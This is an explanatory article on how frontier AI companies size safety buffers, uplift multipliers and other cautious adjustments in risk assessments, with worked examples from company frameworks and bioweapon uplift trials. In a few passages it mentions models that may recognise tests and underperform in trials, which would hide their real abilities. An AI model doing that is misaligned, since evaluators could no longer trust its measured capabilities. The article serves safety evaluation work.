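# Ad hoc conservative adjustments in AI risk estimates and safety cases

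## What a conservative adjustment is and where it enters an AI risk assessment

A conservative adjustment is a change an assessor makes to an estimate, threshold or rating so that any error is more likely to be on the safe side. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, make these adjustments when they judge whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or do serious damage by itself.

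There are four main kinds of conservative adjustment. A safety buffer is a gap a company keeps between the level at which it acts and the level it believes is dangerous. An uplift multiplier is the ratio of performance or risk with AI help to performance or risk without it. It becomes a conservative adjustment when the assessor uses a larger ratio than the evidence supports, to be safe. A haircut is a percentage the assessor takes off a measurement that seems too high. The fourth kind is a rating the assessor raises one step out of caution, for instance from "very low" to "low".

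An adjustment is ad hoc when its size is based on neither data nor a model of the error it is meant to cover. A buffer that someone picked in a meeting may turn out to be about right, but nobody can check it in advance or say what new evidence should shrink or enlarge it.

### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help amateurs make a biological weapon. (All the figures in this walk-through are illustrative.)

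Assessors begin with a threat scenario, a path from something the model can do to people being harmed. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a map of such paths a risk model. For biological attacks, they suggest that separate assessors each judge one stage, from the first idea through acquisition to release, so that no one person has to estimate the whole path.

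A conservative adjustment can also enter at the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. No test directly measures "significantly", so staff have to choose a score that stands in for it. For example, they might believe that a model scoring 80% on a laboratory-planning test would give that kind of help, but decide to act at 60%. The 20-point difference is a safety buffer that leaves room for progress between rounds of tests and for the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a determined user could draw out.

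Then staff test the model and its safeguards. Say they try 100 times to get harmful help past the model's filter, and the filter stops 95. An assessor who suspects that outside attackers are more inventive than the staff might credit the filter with stopping only 80. This adjustment lowers the measured score by about 16%, but it quadruples the share of attempts that get through, from 5% to 20%, and the risk depends on that share.

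Suppose the yearly chance of an attack without AI is 1 in 10,000, and a trial found that novices succeed 1.5 times as often with the unfiltered model. If risk rises in proportion to success, and the filter removes added risk in proportion to what it stops, the filtered model adds 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 in a million per year. This is the best estimate, meaning the assessor's probability-weighted average with no allowance for caution. If the assessor instead uses an uplift multiplier of 3 and keeps the cautious assumption that the filter lets through 20% of the added risk rather than 5%, the figure becomes 0.0001 × 2 × 0.20, or 40 in a million. Two adjustments that each seemed mild together raise the estimate sixteenfold because the inputs are multiplied.

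Many companies rate risk in words rather than numbers, and a conservative adjustment can then raise the rating by one step. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

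The estimate or rating goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misaligned models. Its eight numbered claims begin with "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and lead to an overall assessment of risk. Adjustments are hard to see at this stage, because a claim that some harm is "likely to be mitigated" would be worded the same whether it rested on a best estimate or a heavily padded one. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, and padding the other claims cannot correct a mistake there (model doubt, in the language of risk assessment).

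The last stage is the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, its subject experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If the risk estimate includes allowances for caution and the benefit estimate doesn't, they need to know that, and they can't learn it from a one-word rating such as "low".

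### Conservative relative to which decision?

A number is conservative only relative to a particular decision, so the same discount can be cautious for one decision and incautious for another.

Marking down a score is cautious when a high score is evidence of safety, as with the filter in the walk-through. Reducing the filter's score of 95 made the company act as if things were worse than measured. On the laboratory-planning test, however, a high score is evidence of danger. Suppose the model scores 65%, above the company's action level of 60%. If an assessor takes a tenth off, reasoning that tests overstate what models can do, the score falls to 58.5% and the company doesn't apply the stronger safeguards. The assessor is being just as careful not to trust a score too readily, but this time the markdown reduces safety.

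A similar case has come up in practice with Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research. One way of meeting the threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. According to the commentator Markus Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet twofold. The private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. Leaning downward from a figure that close to the threshold is incautious in the sense used here, because an error would understate the speedup. The company's judgment may still have been correct, and it may have had good grounds for it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section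 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The same estimate can also inform two decisions for which caution requires opposite adjustments. Suppose a company estimates how good its model is at finding flaws in software. Rounding the estimate up is cautious when deciding whether to release the model to outside users, but reckless when deciding whether to rely on it to check the company's own code for sabotage. A single "conservative" figure would be wrong for one of these decisions, which is a good reason for the assessor to pass on the best estimate and let the people making each decision add their own allowance.

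### What an ad hoc adjustment resembles

Correcting a known bias also changes a number, and can look like a conservative adjustment. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated grader passes 60 of a model's 100 answers. Experts re-mark all 100, reject 12 of the passes and restore 2 of the fails, so the corrected score is 50. The experts based the ten-point reduction on data, and they would have raised the score if the errors had run the other way. The corrected score is therefore a better best estimate, not a deliberately cautious one. Subtracting ten points because graders are "usually a bit generous" also gives 50, but that adjustment is ad hoc. Re-marking only the passes falls between the two, because it uses data but can only lower the score.

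A statistical confidence limit is closer to a real allowance for error, since it deliberately gives a worse figure than the one observed. The difference is that it has a derivation. Say a safeguard faces 300 independent trials and never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

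(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

For small *p* the left side is approximately e^(−300*p*), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* ≈ 3/300, or 1%. In general, the limit after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 such trials would give a limit of 0.1%. The "95%" means that if the true rate were 1% or more, 300 trials without a failure would happen at most about one time in twenty.

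"Triple it to be safe" also uses the number 3, but no such reasoning supports it. The table compares the two for 300 trials.

| Failures in 300 trials | Observed rate | 95% upper limit | Observed rate tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.33% | about 1.6% | 1% |
| 30 | 10% | about 13% | 30% |

Tripling the observed failure rate gives no protection when there are no failures, which is when an assessor is most tempted to relax. It gives too little protection after one failure and far more than sampling error requires after thirty. This is because the multiplier stays at three however many trials the assessor runs, whereas the upper confidence limit moves closer to the observed rate as evidence builds up.

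However, the limit accounts only for sampling error, which is often the smallest concern. The calculation requires independent trials, and 300 rewordings of 20 basic requests are much closer to 20 independent trials than to 300. It also requires trials that resemble real use. Staff write the test requests, whereas attackers look for whatever the staff did not think of and try repeatedly. At a true failure rate of 1% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own misalignment argument and concedes that such awareness may be more common than it believes. An assessor may well be right to raise the 1% to, say, 5% to account for these problems. But only the first 1% is derived, so it would be honest to report the other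 four percentage points separately as an ad hoc adjustment.

A cautious decision rule leaves the estimate alone and lowers the probability at which the company acts. Suppose the harm would be 50 times as bad as delaying the release. Delay is then worth it whenever the probability of harm is above 1 in 50, or 2%, so the company should delay at a best estimate of 3%, without any padding. Anyone who thinks the harm would be worse can raise the ratio and recalculate the threshold. If the assessor has also tripled the estimate "because the stakes are high", the company will delay at any true best estimate above about 0.67%, which counts the same aversion to harm twice.

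Koessler and colleagues recommend caution of this kind. They treat the level of a threshold as a trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers, and they favour a "margin of safety" that grows with how serious and how irreversible the harm would be. They give the example of the Dutch nuclear industry, which has turned this into a formula. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × *N* people is 1 in 100,000 divided by *N*², so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times less likely. Because the formula is explicit, people can dispute the choice of the square. For AI, the advice to keep a larger margin for worse harms doesn't include a size, so a company that follows it still has to decide how large the margin should be. If it simply picks a size, the margin is as ad hoc as any other.

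### Why AI assessors rely on judgement

Ideally, assessors would derive every allowance, and in some industries they can come much closer to doing so. US aviation authorities hold that failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body for frontier developers, attributes aviation's success with such limits to empirical data and well-understood ways of failing. AI has little of either. There are few past disasters to count and the next one may not resemble them, so, according to Koessler and colleagues, estimates have to depend on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. They add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse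 them.

Models also change faster than anyone can study them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of change. The frameworks change too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and says in the latest that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. If a team measures how far its tests understate one model's abilities, the company will be testing another model by the time the team has an answer, and applying the old correction to the new model is itself a judgement.

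The last reason is that thresholds often measure capability rather than risk. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example that the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold limits what the model can do. Capability is easier to test, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared. But risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how competent they are and how well prepared society is, which a capability test doesn't measure. Assessors therefore have to estimate likely harm from what the model can do, and without a worked-out risk model they tend to use a buffer or a multiplier.

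Koessler and colleagues propose that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use risk models to find the capabilities at which risk would exceed that level, and make those the capability thresholds. Companies would still base day-to-day decisions mainly on these thresholds, because risk estimates are too unreliable to use alone. In 2024 they saw companies asking mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants. Such a threshold already includes an unknown amount of caution before anyone adds a buffer. They also warn that a company that has to stay under a risk limit benefits from a low estimate, and that an uncertain, subjective method makes it easier to produce one. Their proposed checks include outside assessors and regulators who verify the company's estimates.

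## Safety buffers below capability thresholds

A safety buffer has to cover both progress between tests and the elicitation gap, which need different remedies. Testing twice as often roughly halves the progress a company can miss between tests. It doesn't reduce the elicitation gap, because the same team with the same prompts and tools will tend to overlook the same abilities each time. More frequent testing may even widen the gap if staff have less time for each round.

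### What the published frameworks provide

In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which is roughly the amount of computing a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If a new method gets twice as much out of each operation, effective compute doubles for the same number of operations. The company committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The buffer was larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue while staff ran the tests.

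The reason for the sixfold figure covers only progress between tests. If a model reaches the full fourfold increase just before a test, a factor of 1.5 remains for training during the test and for anything the testers miss. Anthropic did require elicitation close to the best it could manage. It also acknowledged that later safety levels might need a more conservative buffer because elicitation techniques were improving, but gave no figure.

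Anthropic derived the size of the buffer from its testing schedule, but the test score it used to implement the buffer was ad hoc. For autonomous abilities, it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and set the trigger at half the tasks. It called 50% a conservative choice that implemented the buffer, but offered no evidence that a model passing half the tasks was a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. The true distance could have been twofold or twentyfold.

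Stating the buffer's size had an advantage because staff could discover that it was too big, which they could not do with a buffer described only as "appropriate". If a test triggered before the next level's safeguards were ready, staff had to pause training and investigate. If they found that the buffer was more than sixfold and the model was not close to dangerous, they were to write new tests.

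Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval to six months. Version 3.0, in February 2026, reorganised the policy around risk reports and a safety roadmap, and the July version kept that structure. Any allowance for progress or weak elicitation is now part of the safety case in a risk report, where it is hard to see.

In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned "early warning evaluations" that would leave an adequate buffer below each capability threshold. Later versions define an "alert threshold" as the test result at which a model might reach the capability threshold before the next round of tests. This definition is sensible because the buffer should be as large as the progress a model could make between rounds.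 But the framework doesn't give the size of the buffer or the rate of progress the company assumes, so outsiders can't check whether the buffer is large enough.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, which the Future of Life Institute hosts as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign must include the margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

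- the sources of risk, for example if the model's abilities improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example if testers under-elicited the model or similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards, which people might get around or switch off.

The first two areas include the errors described above, while the third concerns the protections around the model. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or a method for calculating it. It does call for an estimate of when the company expects to have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far, along with the estimate's assumptions and uncertainties, and a company could use this to calculate a margin. Under Measure 7.2, the company must also describe its margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, so officials can at least ask where a number came from.

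Sample policies written for other companies are no more specific. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, sets a fourfold testing interval and a six-month limit. A footnote refers to a discussion of the safety margin that the template doesn't contain. In an example framework that follows the EU Code, METR (2025) lists "appropriate safety margins" as a requirement.

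| Framework | Test at least every | Size of buffer | Reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× effective compute and 3 months | 6× effective compute | Must exceed the 4× interval |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× effective compute and 3 months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) | Not stated | Must last until the next tests |
| EU Code, 2025 | Company sets its own trigger points | Not stated | Must reflect three areas of uncertainty |
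| METR template | 4× effective compute and 6 months | Not stated | None |

METR's template has a better approach, in which companies publish two scores for a threshold. The first is an early-warning score, and the company is confident that a model scoring below it has not reached the threshold. The second is the company's best estimate of what a model that had reached the threshold would score. The buffer is the difference between the two scores, so anyone could calculate it.

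A company also needs to decide how confident it wants to be that its buffer is large enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve company frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that hasn't defined this can't say whether its buffer should be large enough nine times in ten or 999 times in 1,000, which could require very different buffers. The scores reflect written commitments, so a company may do better in private.

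### How large a buffer needs to be

The basic calculation is short. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year and *t* is the time between tests in years. Suppose also that better elicitation would improve the model as much as multiplying its effective compute by *k*. The buffer then has to be at least

*g*ᵗ × *k*

As an illustration, if growth is tenfold a year and tests are every three months, progress between tests is a factor of 10 to the power 0.25, or about 1.8. A fourfold buffer is then ample if elicitation is perfect. If the elicitation gap is worth a factor of 5, the required buffer rises to about ninefold, so a fourfold buffer would be too small, as would the sixfold buffer that Anthropic chose in 2023. The table, also illustrative, shows the required buffer for other testing intervals and elicitation gaps at the same growth rate.

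| Time between tests | No elicitation gap | Gap worth 2× | Gap worth 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 6.3 | 15.8 |

With a fivefold gap, a sixfold buffer would be slightly too small even if the company tested monthly. The company would do better to put its effort into elicitation. The testing interval should also include the time the tests take. If staff need a month to finish a quarterly round while training continues, the relevant period is four months and the required buffer is nearly elevenfold.

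An elicitation gap that a company has measured is a known bias, so it belongs in the best estimate. The buffer then has to cover only the uncertainty that remains, such as the chance that the gap is 8 when the company's measurements point to 5. (Choosing a pessimistic value for every factor would compound the caution.)

The formula assumes that tests reliably detect whatever ability the staff elicit. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens when they don't. They put danger on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate, which can therefore be too low but never too high. Suppose the tests have the same sensitivity, *r*, at every level. Once a model has risen a distance *d* above the alert level, the probability that the tests have detected the crossing is

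1 − e^(−*rd*)

The company has a 95% chance of a warning by the time the model becomes dangerous if the distance *d* between the alert level and the dangerous level is about 3/*r*. Tests half as sensitive would need twice the distance. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that detection rates will usually be hard to quantify, so a company can't simply calculate its buffer this way. In their model, if no test can detect abilities between the alert level and the dangerous one, *r* is zero over that range and an AI model can cross the whole buffer unnoticed.

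Steady growth is another doubtful assumption. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

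If a company inferred effective compute from loss along a fixed curve, the exponent in the formula would also grow about sevenfold. A quarterly factor of 1.2 (an illustrative figure) would become 1.2 to the power 7, or about 3.6. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR's range for the acceleration is four to ten times, which would put the new quarterly factor between 2.1 and 6.2. At the top of that range, progress between tests alone would use up a sixfold buffer.

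The actual danger may not have grown nearly that fast, because broader measures of capability showed no equivalent acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set was small. Still, a company that had set its buffer in 2025 using the previous three years of loss data would have got it wrong, even though the data were good.

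### Is effective compute still a usable unit?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A buffer measured in training compute would have missed most of that progress.

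Kaplan's point doesn't rule out effective compute, which is supposed to include better algorithms. But a company has to estimate most of the quantity, because it can count operations but must infer how much more each one now achieves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) placed models and benchmarks on a common scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 1.6 each quarter even if a company never used more computing. The tenfold growth in the example above would need only another 1.7-fold a year from extra computing, so it is plausible. But the sixfold rate is an average for the field, and a company needs a figure for its own next model.

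That figure can depend on the size of the training run in which the company measures it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a change in a model's design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A team that measured the gain only in the small run would think it had used hardly any of its buffer, even though training the full-sized model had become four times as efficient.

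A bigger problem arises if the company tracks effective compute by loss, the example Anthropic gave in 2023. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and science problems. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but Radar Digital gives their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index as 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The test settings varied between models, so small differences may mean little. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

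With a loss-based measure, the fourfold trigger would not have required a new test between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had partly foreseen this problem, so it also tested at fixed intervals. These prompt another test, but they don't indicate how much of a sixfold buffer a few months of reinforcement learning have used up.

A capability index avoids some of these problems because it scores the finished model, including gains from reinforcement learning. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic used one, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. The method infers each model's ability from its results on many benchmarks of different difficulty, even when models have not all taken the same ones. But progress on the index isn't steady either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began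 rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived.

An index of general ability also doesn't measure how close a model is to a particular danger. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that two models can perform similarly on general tests while one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk. A company could decide to act ten points below the index score at which it fears dangerous biological ability, but without data linking the index to biological ability, the ten points would be as ad hoc as Anthropic's figure of 50% of tasks.

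### How large elicitation gaps are

Few published studies measure capability gains in training compute, the buffer's own unit. The most direct measurement is an older one from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, in which Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools, and software that lets it work in several steps. For each technique, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

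The illustrative factor of 5 is therefore not extreme. With a factor of 20, the quarterly buffer would have to be about 36. These figures are better evidence of what can happen when someone invents a good technique after testing ends than of the gap left by a modern test. Testers now use many of the same techniques, which narrows the gap, and the gains came from benchmarks that suited each technique.

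More recent work mostly reports scores. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for models with low and high elicitation, which differed in their tools, prompts and supporting software. For the start of 2026, it forecast a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair problems, of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with the best available. A company that tested with the simpler set-up would have expected the model to fail nearly half the tasks, when with the better set-up it could fail only about one in eight. These forecasts cover one kind of work, and the gap between them doesn't convert into a factor of effective compute.

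The Claude and o3 scores above show how much the later stages of training can add, but most outsiders couldn't reproduce that training. The relevant gap depends on the attacker, since a user who can only send requests to a model has fewer options than someone who has stolen it. The EU Code, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation that matches what potential misusers could do. METR's template sets a stricter standard, the effort that a malicious actor with the full model and its code might make.

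Anthropic also allows for imperfect elicitation by counting one success in ten tries as a pass. The company reasoned that a model which succeeds 10% of the time could probably be improved easily. If the tries are independent, such a model has a 65% chance of passing (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance. The rule therefore makes a large allowance for abilities that appear occasionally, but none for an ability that never appears until someone finds the right prompt, which is the more worrying gap.

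A company could derive its allowance from its own record, as the Code's mention of past accuracy suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that it compared its test results for its last ten models with what outside users eventually achieved, and that users exceeded the tests by at most fourfold. If the next model is no different in kind from those ten, the chance that its gap will be the largest yet is 1 in 11. The company could then defend a fourfold allowance with data and say roughly how often it would fail. However, ten models is a small sample, and a new training method could make the record irrelevant.

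### Testing the worst case directly

Another option is to try to close the elicitation gap before release. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how staff acted as attackers and tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in two areas, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

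For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with web browsing available to the model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared the retrained versions with other open-weight models and with o3, which OpenAI had assessed as below its "High" capability threshold in both areas.

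The retrained models did worse than o3. gpt-oss may have slightly raised the biological capability available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary test plus a guessed multiplier, because OpenAI knew the model well and was better at reinforcement learning than most attackers would be. In the illustrative calculation, if such work cut the remaining elicitation gap from 5 to 1.5, the quarterly buffer would need to be only about 2.7, so a fourfold buffer would be enough.

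"Worst case" still overstates what the study tested, because it covered only two areas and one team's ideas. The comparison with o3 also depends on o3's own assessment being correct. If OpenAI had under-elicited o3, a model that did worse than o3 could still be over the threshold. Solving practice challenges is also different from attacking a defended network.

The buffer calculation also assumes that a company will test again in a few months and can respond to what it finds, for example by withdrawing the model. A company can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Attackers can keep applying new techniques to gpt-oss for as long as copies exist, so the margin at release has to cover every later improvement in elicitation, including techniques nobody had thought of when the model was released in August 2025.

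## Uplift multipliers in misuse risk estimates

A safety buffer concerns what a model can do, but an estimate of misuse risk also depends on how much a person gains by using the model. The usual measure of that gain is an uplift multiplier, which compares either performance or risk with and without the model. Researchers can measure performance in a trial, for example by counting how many people finish a task, but they can't measure the risk of an attack that way. An assessor who writes that AI "triples the risk" has therefore usually taken a performance ratio and assumed that risk rises by the same ratio.

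### How the control group limits the ratio

If people without AI score *c* on a task and people with AI score *a*, the multiplier is *a*/*c*. Since *a* can't exceed 100%, the multiplier can't exceed 1/*c*. It is at most 4 if people without AI score 25%, and at most 2 if they score 50%.

The same AI can therefore look weak or strong depending on the control group. In this illustrative table, AI brings every group up to 60%.

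| Participants | Score without AI | Multiplier | Gain in percentage points | Highest possible multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with a short deadline | 10% | 6 | 50 | 10 |
| Novices with a long deadline | 25% | 2.4 | 35 | 4 |
| Trained biologists | 50% | 1.2 | 10 | 2 |

The gain in percentage points is a useful check on the ratio, especially when success is rare. As an illustration, if AI raises successes from 1 to 5 per 1,000 attempts, the uplift is fivefold but adds only 4 successes. A threefold uplift from 200 to 600 would add 400.

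An uplift multiplier also depends on the control group's tools. Anthropic gives its control groups the internet because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. For its capability threshold, however, the company in 2025 measured success against what people could do with 2023 tools, and OpenAI's framework uses 2021 tools. A fixed date keeps the multiplier from shrinking as public tools improve. If a company compared each model only with the previous one, three models in a row could each show a 1.5-fold uplift while the total reached 3.4-fold. But a trial cannot easily give its control group the internet of 2021, so the policy and the trial may use different comparisons. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) adds that credible baselines are hard to set because biological data are uncertain and much laboratory skill is tacit.

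### The weapons-planning trial for Claude Opus 4

Few companies had published human uplift trials by mid-2025. Of the seven developers assessed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic received credit for one.

Anthropic reported the trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic calculated multipliers of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

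The company compared these multipliers with two bounds. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk "at acceptable levels", while an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have given a multiplier of only 4, below the upper bound. The system card gives "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" as an alternative. If that means the difference between the two scores, the assisted group would have needed to score 105%. A control score of 20% and an assisted score of 100% would exactly meet both thresholds, so Anthropic may have expected its control group to do worse.

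The company used the trial mainly to rule out danger, and the lower bound matters most for that purpose. Opus 4 would have exceeded it with a score of just over 70%. But the groups were too small to place a model reliably on one side of 2.8. If we take the stated margins at face value, the control score could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%. With the Opus 4 score held at 63%, the multiplier would lie between 1.7 and 5.3, a range that includes both bounds.

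Anthropic attributed the bounds to a "threat analysis" and said its best estimates of real-world uplift relied on a probabilistic model. The system card includes neither, so outsiders can't tell whether 2.8 came from a calculation or from a judgement about what is "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues found the same problem across the industry, where thresholds use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

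Anthropic did explain one conservative choice. A trial of planning is a much weaker stand-in for a real attack because a written plan leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, but the company applied a similar uplift threshold to it "to be conservative". This is cautious if AI helps more with writing plans than with carrying them out, but the cap on the ratio makes it less so.

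It's also unclear what a ratio of rubric scores means. A plan that earns 63% of the marks isn't 2.5 times as likely to work as one that earns 25%. Every participant's plan had critical failures. If those failures would have ruined the plans, the success rate was zero in every group, and a ratio of success rates can't be calculated.

Although an uplift of 2.53 was below the lower bound, Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and released Opus 4 with them. Expert testing and automated tests had also increased its concern. Because the groups had only about ten people, it was sensible to treat a result just below the bound as if it had reached it. The adjustment was also ad hoc, since the company gave no rule for how close to the bound a result had to be to be treated this way.

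The same question arose with later models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4 had a multiplier of 1.82 in a separate trial with experts. Its successor, Opus 4.5, reached 1.97, just under the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that these trials are small and reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. They add that a model may underperform if it recognises that it is in a trial.

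### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to a group with AI (77 people) or a group with the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model part of the process of making a virus. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers off. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

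The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, one more person finishing in the AI group would have raised the ratio by about 0.2.

After the trial, the researchers decided to pool the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. It gave an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which means that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. People with AI also tended to get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

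| Trial and outcome | Control | With AI | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, Claude Opus 4 (average score) | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | 4 |
| Planning, Claude Sonnet 4 (average score) | 25% | 42% | 1.70 | 4 |
| Laboratory, three core tasks (success rate) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 15.2 |
| Laboratory, cell culture only (success rate) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 1.8 |

Cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) shows the effect of the cap within a single trial. Novices without AI did much better at it than the researchers had expected, so AI couldn't have raised success more than 1.8-fold. A ratio of 1.25 is therefore a larger share of the possible uplift in cell culture than it would be for the core tasks as a whole.

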